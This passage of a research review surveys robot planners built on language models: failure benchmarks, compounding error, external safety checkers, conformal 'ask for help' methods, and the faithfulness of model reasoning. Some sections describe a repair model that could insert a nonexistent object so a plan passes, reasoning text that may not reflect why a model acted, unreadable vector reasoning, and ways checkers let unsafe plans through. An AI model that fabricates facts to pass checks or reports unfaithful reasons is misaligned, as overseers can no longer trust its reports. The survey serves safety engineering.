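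The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and inapplicable actions accounted for 84% of their failures. But infrequent inspection can't be the whole explanation, because the models that planned ahead did better without being able to inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic didn't help. The critic mostly used up the allowed calls, and the share of attempts that ended in an inapplicable action barely changed.

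The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. They called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 episodes.

### What newer models do better

The 78% and 40% are poor estimates of what a current planner can do, because the four models tested are very far from the frontier. The team chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because they don't do extended reasoning before answering. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new and much harder PDDL tasks. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 20, while GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234.

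Current models are also much better at acting step by step. Huang and colleagues tested ten models on 157 planning tasks in simulated homes and laboratories. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 48.4%. The tasks differ from those in the formal study, and one wrong action did not end an attempt, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly to measure progress. All ten models failed the same fifteen tasks, eight of which required the agent to sit down.

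The evidence on impossible tasks is more mixed. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of them impossible, often by a narrow margin, such as needing 187 units when 186 are available. GPT-6.1 Sol identified 99.6% of the impossible problems and wrongly rejected 0.8% of the solvable ones. GPT-6 Luna identified 92.2% of the impossible problems.

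However, these problems stated every constraint in text, and the required answer format included a way to declare a problem infeasible. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a different kind of problem, detection fell sharply for most models when the prompt offered no such option. A robot's planner may have to work out the facts from a camera image, and its prompt may not mention that it can decline.

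*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It paired 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, and gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary planning prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined the instruction in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's robot planner, did so in 16.5%. On average, the models questioned or declined 41.3% of instructions when the object was missing, but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. In those ambiguous cases, GPT-5.4 usually picked one of the objects. By another model's count, GPT-5.4 also hallucinated a target that was not in the picture in 430 cases.

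These models are a generation older than GPT-6, and some of the failures are debatable. For example, Yeke and colleagues count a plan to search for a missing object as a failure, but a person who asks for a mug may well want the robot to look for it in the next room.

### SIMMER: plans that run and still fail

Lu and colleagues built SIMMER to find errors that don't block any step. It has 100 cooking tasks in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 plausible interactions. A planner receives the goal and a full description of the kitchen, then writes the whole plan. A program runs the plan line by line and records each step whose preconditions are not met.

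The program also tracks properties that appear in no precondition. If raw chicken touches a cutting board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does any lettuce that touches it later. After the last step, the program checks for contaminated or uncooked food and for appliances left on. Some rules are so strict that SIMMER may fail a plan that many home cooks would accept. For example, a plan must include washing eggshells before cracking the eggs.

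The team tested six models from March 2026 or earlier. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans out of 100. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures, 56. Between 20% and 45% of each model's plans contained an irreversible failure. Hallucinated objects caused only a small share of the blocked steps, probably because the prompt listed every object. Far more steps were blocked because the plan required the robot to hold more than one thing at a time.

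Lu and colleagues then tried two remedies. In self-refinement, the model reviews its draft against a checklist and writes a corrected version. In what they call counterfactual foresight, it predicts the consequences of each step before adding it to the plan, and changes the step if it finds a problem. There were 100 tasks, so each number below is both a count and a percentage.

| Model | Error-free, first draft | Error-free, self-refined | Error-free, foresight | Latent failures, first draft | Latent failures, self-refined | Latent failures, foresight |
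|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 35 | 54 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 24 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 44 | 52 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

Foresight cut latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it cut Claude's irreversible failures by 75%. But slightly fewer of these two models' plans had a latent failure after self-refinement than after foresight. Foresight's main advantage was that it prevented more blocked steps. Neither remedy helped Llama or Qwen much, and slightly more of the plans by Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen had irreversible failures after self-refinement.

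Some of GPT-5.4's and Claude's improvement with foresight may come from extra reasoning rather than from the prompt. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for its first drafts and at high effort with foresight, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only with foresight. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same and it still went from one error-free plan to 26, so the prompt probably does help.

Both prompts also list hazards that SIMMER checks for, such as raw meat and appliances left on. The experiment therefore shows that a good model can avoid dangers it is told about, but not that it would think of others. In a test with GPT-5.4, asking only for careful state tracking reduced blocked steps from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged at about 1.1. Asking only for safety checks halved the latent failures.

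### Why feedback misses latent failures

A robot that gets stuck can often recover. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes agents that were told to put all the objects on a shelf, took the order literally and tried to pick up a large television. The environment did not allow this, and the failed grasp showed the agents that something was wrong. They reported the failure and still put away the mug, the box and the cube.

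A contaminated cutting board provides no such signal, because a knife cuts just as well on it. The precondition for cutting holds, the completion check passes once the lettuce is chopped, and the planner moves on to the next subgoal. Lu and colleagues measured this effect by giving GPT-5.4 step-by-step feedback from the simulator. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and acting, blocked steps fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Inner Monologue had a similar effect. The researchers attribute the rise to the actions added to repair blocked steps, since each extra action is another chance to spread contamination.

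Whether a failure is latent depends on what the robot checks. A camera can detect that a stove is on, so a state report that covers appliances would give the planner a chance to turn it off. Bacteria are invisible, but an engineer can add "the board is clean" to the preconditions for cutting vegetables and have a program record what has touched the board. If the plan then omits washing a dirty board, the cutting step is blocked and ordinary feedback catches the mistake. This works only for hazards that someone has thought of. The external checkers that some systems run before acting have the same limit.

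### Proposed causes

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute hallucinated plans partly to training. Developers mostly optimise language models to complete tasks under ideal conditions, so the models get little training in refusing impossible ones. The single false refusal in 1,440 episodes fits this explanation. So does a further test by Yeke and colleagues, who added a policy to the prompt allowing the planner to hold back. The rate of holding back rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could evidently detect many of the problems but defaulted to carrying out the request.

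None of these studies compared models with different training, so the cause is only inferred from behaviour. Every instruction in that benchmark requires the planner to hold back, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%, and the test can't measure how many reasonable requests the new prompt would also block.

Poor state tracking is a second cause, and it persists in current models. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5 at breaking a task into steps but 34.7 at choosing the next step partway through. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 and 39.0. Difficulty alone may not explain the gap, because ACE-Brain-0.7, a model trained for robots, was worse than both at breaking tasks down (67.7) but better at choosing the next step (52.1). The two general models seem able to outline a task but have trouble tracking how much of it is done.

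Planners also sometimes act before gathering the facts they need. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures in ALFWorld, a text-based household benchmark, and 30 in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. It found this error in 8 of the ALFWorld failures and 11 of the AppWorld failures. One agent that had to delete a payment card from every app deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it.

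### How small error rates multiply

Suppose that each step of a plan is right with probability p and that errors are independent. The chance that all N steps are right is

p^N

With p = 0.99 and 20 steps, this is about 0.82, so nearly one plan in five contains an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where the chance falls below one half. The same formula makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves it for the number of steps a model can complete with a given success rate s:

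N = ln s / ln p

If each step of a plan succeeds independently with probability p, raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length at which half of all plans succeed, from about 69 steps to about 138. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats this length as a half-life, but offers the constant failure rate as a baseline rather than a law.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a robot makes no errors in 95% of kitchens, but in the other 5%, where the lighting is bad, it gets each step right with probability 0.8. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but its chance of getting 20 steps right is about 0.95, compared with 0.82 if errors were independent. This is because the errors cluster in the few badly lit kitchens, where the robot almost always gets at least one of the 20 steps wrong.

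Software agents have done both worse and better than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 episodes. One Qwen model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33.0%. The average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to about 34%. This does not refute the formula, because an average over strong and weak models can easily exceed its prediction even if each model follows it. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), concludes that long runs tend to either end well or derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet predict which.

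Performance also seems to worsen within a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents seldom recovered after an error. Some of the drop may be because later steps are harder. But Corrêa and colleagues report a valid GPT-5 plan with 1,729 steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of producing a valid plan that long, so GPT-5 must be far more reliable than that on tasks of this kind, where the same few actions repeat.

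The formula gives the chance of making no errors, but a robot can also succeed by correcting its errors. In the model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. Whether a long run survives depends mainly on how often the system detects an error and returns to the clean state. Suppose that 1% of steps go wrong, that three-quarters of these errors block a step, and that the robot always repairs those. Then only 0.25% of steps cause lasting harm, and the chance of completing 20 steps safely rises from 82% without repairs to 95%. For 200 steps, the chance is 61%, and all the failures come from errors that did not block a step.

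## Checking plans and asking for help before acting

The self-refinement and foresight prompts in SIMMER rely on the planner to find its own mistakes. Engineers can instead add a stage between the planner and the low-level policy that decides whether a step may start. This stage can be an external checker, a program that compares the plan with written rules. Or it can estimate how plausible each possible action is and have the robot ask a person when more than one is plausible. With either method, an arm can still swing too fast during an approved step, so the motion itself also needs limits.

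### A mug, a candle and two kinds of rule

Suppose someone asks the mug robot to bring a mug and a candle from the kitchen counter to the sofa. The robot is at the counter with an empty gripper, and the candle is burning. Besides its usual skills, the robot can "put out" a flame. The checker has a list of preconditions in PDDL, such as an empty gripper for "pick up". It also has a rule for the whole plan that the robot must never move while holding an open flame.

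Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not". X means "at the next step", F "at some later step", G "at every step" and U "until". The rule about the flame becomes

G (holding_flame → not moving)

The planner's first draft is "pick up the mug", "pick up the candle", "go to the sofa". The checker starts from the state report and applies the listed effects of each action in turn. After the first step the gripper holds the mug, so the precondition of the second step fails. The checker rejects the draft and returns a message with the failed step and the unmet condition.

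The second draft makes two trips, first with the mug and then with the candle. All the preconditions now hold, but at the second "go to the sofa", holding_flame is true while the robot is moving, so the plan breaks the temporal rule. The planner receives another message and inserts "put out the candle" before the step that picks it up. This third draft passes, and the low-level policy then receives its first subgoal. If the planner had used up its allowed attempts, the robot would have stayed where it was and reported a failure.

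The checker gets its information about the candle from the state report, so if the report lists a candle but omits that it is burning, holding_flame stays false and the second draft passes.

### Who writes the plan and who writes the rules

The candle example follows a design that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named LLM-Modulo in a 2024 position paper. The language model writes candidate plans, and an external verifier decides whether to accept them. The verifier has to be sound, meaning it accepts only plans that satisfy its rules. A weak language model may then waste time or never produce an acceptable plan, but the verifier will reject any plan that breaks the rules.

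*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) applies this loop to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Its language model also translates the rules from English into logic. A human expert reviews each formula, and the model tries again until the expert approves. The system then reuses the approved formula for every later plan for the same task. When a plan is rejected, the model receives the faulty steps and the broken rule, for example that a driver may not visit city B before city A. It then rewrites the whole plan, because steps that are individually acceptable can lead to a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

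Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with SafePilot's, measured in *SafeGen-LLM* what SafePilot adds on 200 planning problems with safety rules. An open model, Qwen3-14B, solved about 1% of the problems alone and 25% with SafePilot. After training on problems of this kind, it solved 95.5% alone and 97.5% with SafePilot, a difference of four problems. SafePilot therefore could not make up for a poor planner and added little to a good one. Its main benefit, which success rates don't measure, was that when the untrained model failed, the result was no plan instead of an unsafe one.

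LLM+P, a 2023 design by Bo Liu and colleagues, uses a classical planning program instead of the language model to search for a plan. An engineer writes the PDDL domain file, which defines the possible actions. The language model writes only the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. One missing fact or bracket can make the problem unsolvable.

*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model even less to write. A small model fills in a form with objects, relations and goals, and a script turns the form into a problem file. If the classical planner then fails, a larger model reads the error message and repairs the file. The team used Qwen3-8B to fill in the form and GPT-4o for repairs and for the two rival systems, and both models are weak by current standards.

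| System | Classical planning problems (160) | Household tasks (12, with 50 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the plan | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| LLM+P | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX without repairs | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| DUPLEX | 97.5% | 83.5% |

LLM+P had only one attempt at each problem file, so the fairest comparison is with DUPLEX without repairs. On the household tasks, LLM+P did worse than a language model that wrote the plan directly. Most of the difference came from the table-setting task, where LLM+P succeeded in 4% of runs.

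The repairs carry a risk that these success rates don't measure. Suppose the planning program finds no way to fetch the mug because the kitchen has no mug. The larger model receives this as an error and could fix it by adding "mug on counter" to the starting state. The program would then return a valid plan for fetching a mug that doesn't exist. Hua and colleagues count a run as a success only if the plan reaches the goal, so recognising an impossible request doesn't count as a success.

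Classical planners also struggle with large problems, because finding a plan can require a search that grows exponentially. Checking a finished plan takes only one pass through its steps. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two classical planners on 48 problems in each of two domains, with a limit of five minutes. The problems were chosen to be hard for classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all of them in about 100 seconds each, while the better classical planner solved 22 in one domain and 31 in the other. With a strong language model, it may make more sense to have the model write the plan and a program check it.

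In LogicGuard, a second language model proposes the rules. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, had o3-mini read records of finished runs by a GPT-4.1 planner and write rules to prevent the mistakes it found. One rule for the game Minecraft is

G (agent_has_wooden_pickaxe → X (not craft_wooden_pickaxe))

which stops the agent from making a tool it already has. With such rules, the share of failed actions in Minecraft fell from 23% to 4.5%. On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. The team applied new rules only to tasks that had failed, for up to two rounds, so a success could not turn into a failure. Some of the gain may simply come from the extra attempts.

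These rules come from wasted actions and error messages, so they would miss a hazard such as a contaminated cutting board, which produces neither. The condition in each rule must also have occurred in a recorded run, so a robot might have to carry a burning candle before LogicGuard could forbid it. LogicGuard accepts safety rules written by experts, but these results come from rules the model wrote itself. LogicGuard also drops a rule after it has blocked the planner a certain number of times. This is reasonable for a rule about pickaxes, but engineers would have to turn it off for the rule about flames, or a planner that kept trying would eventually be allowed to break it.

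A checker can also work while the planner is still generating the plan. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) blocks every token that could not continue an action whose preconditions hold. After "pick up the", for example, the model can name only objects the robot could pick up at that moment. A search procedure then looks for a permitted sequence that reaches the goal. The token filter and the search each solved less than a third of the ALFWorld household tasks alone, but over 95% together. Most of the remaining failures occurred earlier, when a vision-language model explored the home and recorded what was there.

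### Wrong rules and missing facts

The main objection to all these designs is that a checker can approve an unsafe plan if its rules or its model of the situation are wrong or incomplete. Fan and colleagues gave a classical planner a block-stacking problem without the safety rule about the order of two moves. The plan satisfied everything in the planner's input, but its order of moves would have made blocks collide in simulation. When the team ran a similar sequence on a small robot arm, it caused a collision.

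A language model that writes the rules can get them wrong too. Someone who wants the rule about flames might tell it, "Don't move until the flame is out." A literal translation is

(not moving) U flame_out

This version rejects the third draft because the robot takes the mug to the sofa while the candle is still burning on the counter, even though the original rule allows this. It is also too lenient, because an "until" rule stops applying once its second part has come true. If a later step relights the candle, the robot may then carry it through the house, but the G version would still forbid this.

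The model may also hallucinate part of a rule. Hua and colleagues warn that small models can invent objects and predicates (the named properties and relations in a PDDL file). If a rule forbids moving while "torch_lit" is true, but nothing in the system ever sets torch_lit to true, every plan passes the check and the robot looks protected when it isn't. A program can catch invented names by comparing each rule with a list of valid ones, but this won't detect a valid name used in the wrong place.

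*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage: the rules may be wrong, the formal model may be inaccurate, and blocking individual unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe. One of the newest systems, *Soteria* (2026), proves that a plan complies with its rules before any action and monitors the plan while it runs. People still have to validate the rules by hand, the proof assumes that actions have their listed effects, and the proving software may not finish. Trained checkers are faster, but *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that their reliability depends on what their training covered.

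Requiring expert approval, as SafePilot does, is sensible when the rules are few and seldom change. It is harder to sustain if a home robot needs new rules for every household.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Even perfect safety rules can't determine which of two mugs a person wants, because fetching either may be safe. A language model can give the wrong option a high probability, so the probability cut-off for acting needs to be chosen carefully. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing it from cases with known answers. Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues applied it to robot planners in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), under the name KnowNo.

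Engineers first collect calibration situations, each with a list of possible actions and the correct one marked. The language model assigns a probability to each action. The score for a situation is 1 minus the probability of the correct action, so a high score means that the model did badly. With N situations and an accepted error rate α, the engineers sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position

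k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile q. From then on, the robot considers every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If there is only one, it acts, and otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose there are 19 calibration situations and the engineers accept an error rate of 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.58, 0.70 and 0.85, the 18th is 0.70, and the cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The robot is now at a counter with a blue mug and a white mug, and the model assigns these probabilities:

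| Action | "Bring the mug" | "Bring the blue mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the blue mug | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Pick up the white mug | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Rinse the blue mug | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For the first request, two actions are above 0.30, so the robot asks which mug the person means. For the second, only one is, so the robot picks up the blue mug.

If the new situation is of the same kind as the 19 calibration situations, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it lands above the 18th calibration score at most 2 times in 20. The correct action is therefore among those considered at least 90% of the time, whether or not the model's probabilities are realistic. An overconfident model leads to a lower cut-off and more questions.

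A stricter target has the same effect. At 95%, k is 19 and the cut-off falls to 0.15, so the robot would also ask if its two best options had probabilities of 0.78 and 0.17. At 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the robot would have to consider every action every time. Engineers need at least 99 calibration situations for a 99% target to be useful.

A 90% guarantee for each step of a plan does not give a 90% guarantee for the whole plan. The usual solution is to score each calibration plan by its worst step. If the model gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, if people answer the robot's questions correctly.

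### Fewer questions

A robot that keeps asking for help is not very autonomous. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions by changing how they train the language model. Ordinary training only rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability, and they add a penalty when both the correct action and the most probable alternative are above the cut-off. The cut-off depends on the model, so they recompute it regularly during training.

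They tested a very small model, Gemma3-1B, on missions in a grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Before training, the model was so often confident in a wrong action that all six possible actions stayed above the cut-off and it needed help at every step. With ordinary training and a target of 95%, it asked for help at 12.7% of steps. Adding the penalty reduced this to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without asking for help from 41.2% to 49.8%. With or without the penalty, the actions it considered included the right one at every step in 98.7% of missions.

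The benefit was largest where the target was loose. With an 85% target, the penalty cut requests for help from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps, but with a 96% target it cut them only from 14.4% to 13.3%. A robot on a hospital ward would need a strict target, so this kind of training may save few interruptions there. A stronger planner might ask less often to begin with, but the study didn't test one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

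The 90% is an average over situations. Suppose that 5% of requests involve hot liquid and that the right action is among those considered in only 14% of these cases. If the figure for all other requests is 94%, the average is still 90%. The method also gives every error the same weight, whether it is bringing the wrong mug or scalding someone. Engineers can calibrate dangerous tasks separately, but they need enough examples of each.

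The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With only 19 situations, there is about an 8% chance that the true rate for the set they have is below 80%. A larger set reduces this uncertainty.

The right action must also be on the list. If someone asks for a mug and there are only two glasses, the model can only spread its probability over wrong actions. One of them may get 0.86, and the robot will hand over a glass without asking. Designers can add an option such as "none of these", but the calibration set then has to include situations where it is correct. The planners in the tests by Yeke and colleagues rarely declined to act when given an ordinary prompt, so a model might give this option a low probability and make the robot ask very often.

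The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. If the engineers collected their situations in tidy kitchens by day, a score from a cluttered kitchen at night is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Wang and colleagues also tested their planner on 80 missions with new objects, and its sets still included the right actions in 98.1% of them. But the change was mild, because these missions were of the same four types as before and took place on a smaller grid.

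A machine can make earlier data inapplicable by changing its own behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a car that starts to drive more aggressively. Pedestrians react differently, so data on how they crossed in front of a slow car no longer applies. They propose adding a safety margin that grows with the size of the change in driving. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car.

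Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, offer a repair for changes that come from outside. They use conformal prediction to decide how much room a vehicle should leave around other road users. The calibration scores measure how wrong earlier forecasts of their movements were. A generative model learns how these scores vary with something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. On the road, the vehicle measures the current density, generates artificial scores to match, and computes a new quantile. It then adds a margin r-dependent in size, where r is an upper limit on the difference between the artificial and the real scores:

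q_robust = q + Δ(r)

The team tested this in a simulated corridor with two other moving agents, using the agents' average sideways speed as the observable quantity. Across ten changed environments, including five that the generative model had not been trained on, the versions with the margin met the 90% target and almost never collided. A version with fixed calibration data often collided when it planned its whole path at the start. Replanning along the way prevented many of these collisions, even where the forecasts were poor.

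The repair assumes that the observable quantity captures whatever has changed, and that r is large enough. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing r requires some prior knowledge, and they estimate it from data on the new conditions or similar ones. They tested a motion planner, not a language model. For the mug robot, the observable quantity might be the light level in the kitchen. A margin of 0.15 would lower the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.15, and the robot would ask more questions in the dark. The margin would not help in a kitchen that is well lit but arranged in a way the engineers never saw.

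## Opacity: why the stack did what it did

A robot can pass every advance check and still break a mug, and then someone has to find out why. The planner computes its output through billions of multiplications that nobody can follow. The low-level policy is a second trained network, and it outputs only numbers. Even an engineer who understood both models might not know which part of the system caused the failure, because the state report, the plan, the completion check and the policy all affect the same movement. Good records help a great deal in finding that part, but they don't explain what happens inside either network.

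### Finding the fault behind a broken mug

Suppose the robot picks up a mug from the counter, sets off for the sofa and drops the mug halfway. The only record is that "go to the sofa" ended with an empty gripper. At least four faults fit this record:

- The state report listed the mug as empty, but it was full of coffee and too heavy for the usual grip.
- The state report correctly listed a full mug, and the planner called "pick up" anyway, although the skill's description limits it to empty ones.
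- The completion check for "pick up" returned success when only two fingertips had closed on the rim, so the robot set off too soon.
- The grip was firm at first, but the policy let the fingers open slightly on the way.

To tell these apart, engineers need to log what each part of the stack passes to the others, with timestamps from the same clock.

| Fault | Log that reveals it | Test that confirms it |
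|---|---|---|
| State report | The report, the camera images from the same moment and the weight measured at the wrist | Correct the report, rerun the planner and see whether the plan changes |
| Plan | The planner's whole prompt and output, with the model version and settings | Run the same prompt many times and count how often the bad step comes back |
| Completion check | Every result of the check, its inputs and the time at which the next subgoal started | In simulation, delay the next subgoal until the grip is firm |
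| Policy | The subgoal as the policy received it, the sensor readings, the motor commands and the grip force | In simulation, start from a firm grip and the right subgoal, and see whether the mug still falls |

If the planner passes a vector instead of a sentence, nobody can read that entry in the log, but engineers can save the vector and feed it to the policy again. A simple count can also be enough to locate a fault. In the DoorKey test, the low success rate could have had many causes, but the count showed that the plan pointer never advanced, so the fault was in how subgoals were matched.

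Some accidents have no single cause. Suppose the state report was wrong and the completion check also fired too early. Engineers rebuild the accident in simulation and run it many times, because the policy acts partly at random. With both faults, the mug falls in 60% of runs (the numbers are invented). Correcting only the report lowers this to 10%, correcting only the check lowers it to 15%, and correcting both lowers it to 5%. Correcting the report alone therefore removes 50 percentage points and correcting the check alone removes 45, but correcting both removes only 55. There is no correct way to divide the blame between the two faults, because most of the falls needed both. The results still show that correcting the report would help more in this kitchen, but they depend on the simulated mug slipping as the real one did, which is hard to guarantee for wet ceramic.

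### What a readable plan would have to provide

Anyone can read a language-model planner's plan, but a step such as "pick up the mug" describes what the robot will attempt, not why. The planner therefore makes the robot less transparent than is often claimed. For the plan to explain the robot's behaviour, the planner has to write down its reasons, those reasons have to reflect the computation that produced the plan, the robot's actions have to follow from the plan, and the policy that produces those actions has to be intelligible. Current systems do not fully meet any of these four conditions.

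#### Planners that write no reasons

The prompt in the Electronic Arts game instructed the planner not to give reasons, in order to save time. In an example from the appendix by Hösch and colleagues, one player is in the zone at full health, and the other is just outside it at 53% health, with an enemy and a health pickup nearby. A log of such a decision would contain the model's full input and output but no reason for the decision.

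Engineers can learn something about why the model made a decision by editing the state report. They could change the second player's health from "MEDIUM" to "LOW" and see whether the model switches that player to "retreat". The model ran with very little randomness, so the test would be repeatable. But one edit would not be enough, because the prompt sets other conditions for a retreat, and the same change in health might have no effect on a player inside the zone. With a dozen facts in the report, there are too many combinations to test them all.

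Other systems reason in vectors. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because a single sentence has to cover many successive actions. Before each series of 16 actions, their model produces up to two "thoughts", each encoded as 128 numbers, and never turns them into text. To keep the thoughts from becoming a code that only the model itself could use, they trained it so that a second copy, with slowly averaged weights, could also use them to predict the right actions. This training makes the thoughts usable by another network without making them readable to people.

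The model's higher success rates give developers a reason to accept that loss. On two real robots, its average success rate on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5. In simulation, its success rate when objects had moved to new positions was 39.3%, against 26.8% for π0.5. Wu and colleagues cite several other 2026 models that reason in vectors, including LaST₀ and Fast-ThinkAct.

The vectors can be partly interpreted. The team reduced them to points on a plot and followed the points as the robot worked. When someone threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right mid-task, the points moved from the pattern typical of socks on the left towards the one for socks on the right. In another trial, people threw irrelevant objects into view, and the points stayed where they were until the green socks appeared. A plot like this might show whether a robot registered that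 the mug had moved. But someone has to work out from earlier runs which region of the plot corresponds to which situation, and an accident may well occur in a situation that none of those runs covered.

#### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Even when a model writes its reasons, they may not be the real ones. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In their example, a car meets a fallen tree in its lane. The model writes that it will change lanes because the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. If that is the real reason, the car should drive straight on if the tree were not there.

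They study driving models that write three pieces of text before choosing a path:

image → scene description → justification → decision → path

The strictest standard is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the text to cause the action. If someone overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the image suggests going straight. Formally, each stage depends only on the one before it, so the image can affect the path only through the text.

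No practical driving model could meet this standard completely. The words "turn right" don't describe the curve of the road, so a model that received only those words couldn't steer. Real models therefore also use the image to compute the path, which means the action may not follow from the text. A more realistic goal is for the text to determine the large decisions and for the image to guide the fine steering.

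Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker standard that an observer can check without intervening. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency: the image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the decision with the path, and the justification with the path. A trace fails if any pair is inconsistent. A mechanistically faithful model would pass every time, but passing doesn't prove that the text caused the action, because the model may have chosen the path first and then written text to match it.

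A stack with a separate planner makes part of the stricter test easy. An engineer can replace "pick up the mug" with "pick up the plate" and see what the robot does. If it still reaches for the mug, the policy is following the image or learned habits instead of the subgoal. However, this doesn't show whether the planner's written reasons influenced the subgoal.

#### What 200 driving samples showed

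Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, on 200 samples. One version had learned to imitate annotated demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. For each sample, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The team then recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

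The version with reinforcement learning improved sideways accuracy most reliably when its reasoning was also better. But it often drove better even when both versions' reasoning was equally detached from the scene, or when the annotator preferred the imitation version's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

Better paths with unchanged text show that the text doesn't account for everything the model learned, but they don't show that the text has no effect. The words may determine whether the car changes lanes, and the training may have improved only how smoothly it does so. The team didn't overwrite any text in this comparison, and some of the categories contain few samples.

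#### Training for consistency

The team then trained a driving model to keep its reasoning consistent. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the five pairs in many examples, and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce the labels. They then used Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward when training the driving model with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American ones. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

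| What the training rewarded | Path error | Consistent on all five pairs | Justification matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning from which the path can be predicted | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning that passes tests with swapped text | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
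| Pinocchio's consistency scores and accurate path | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

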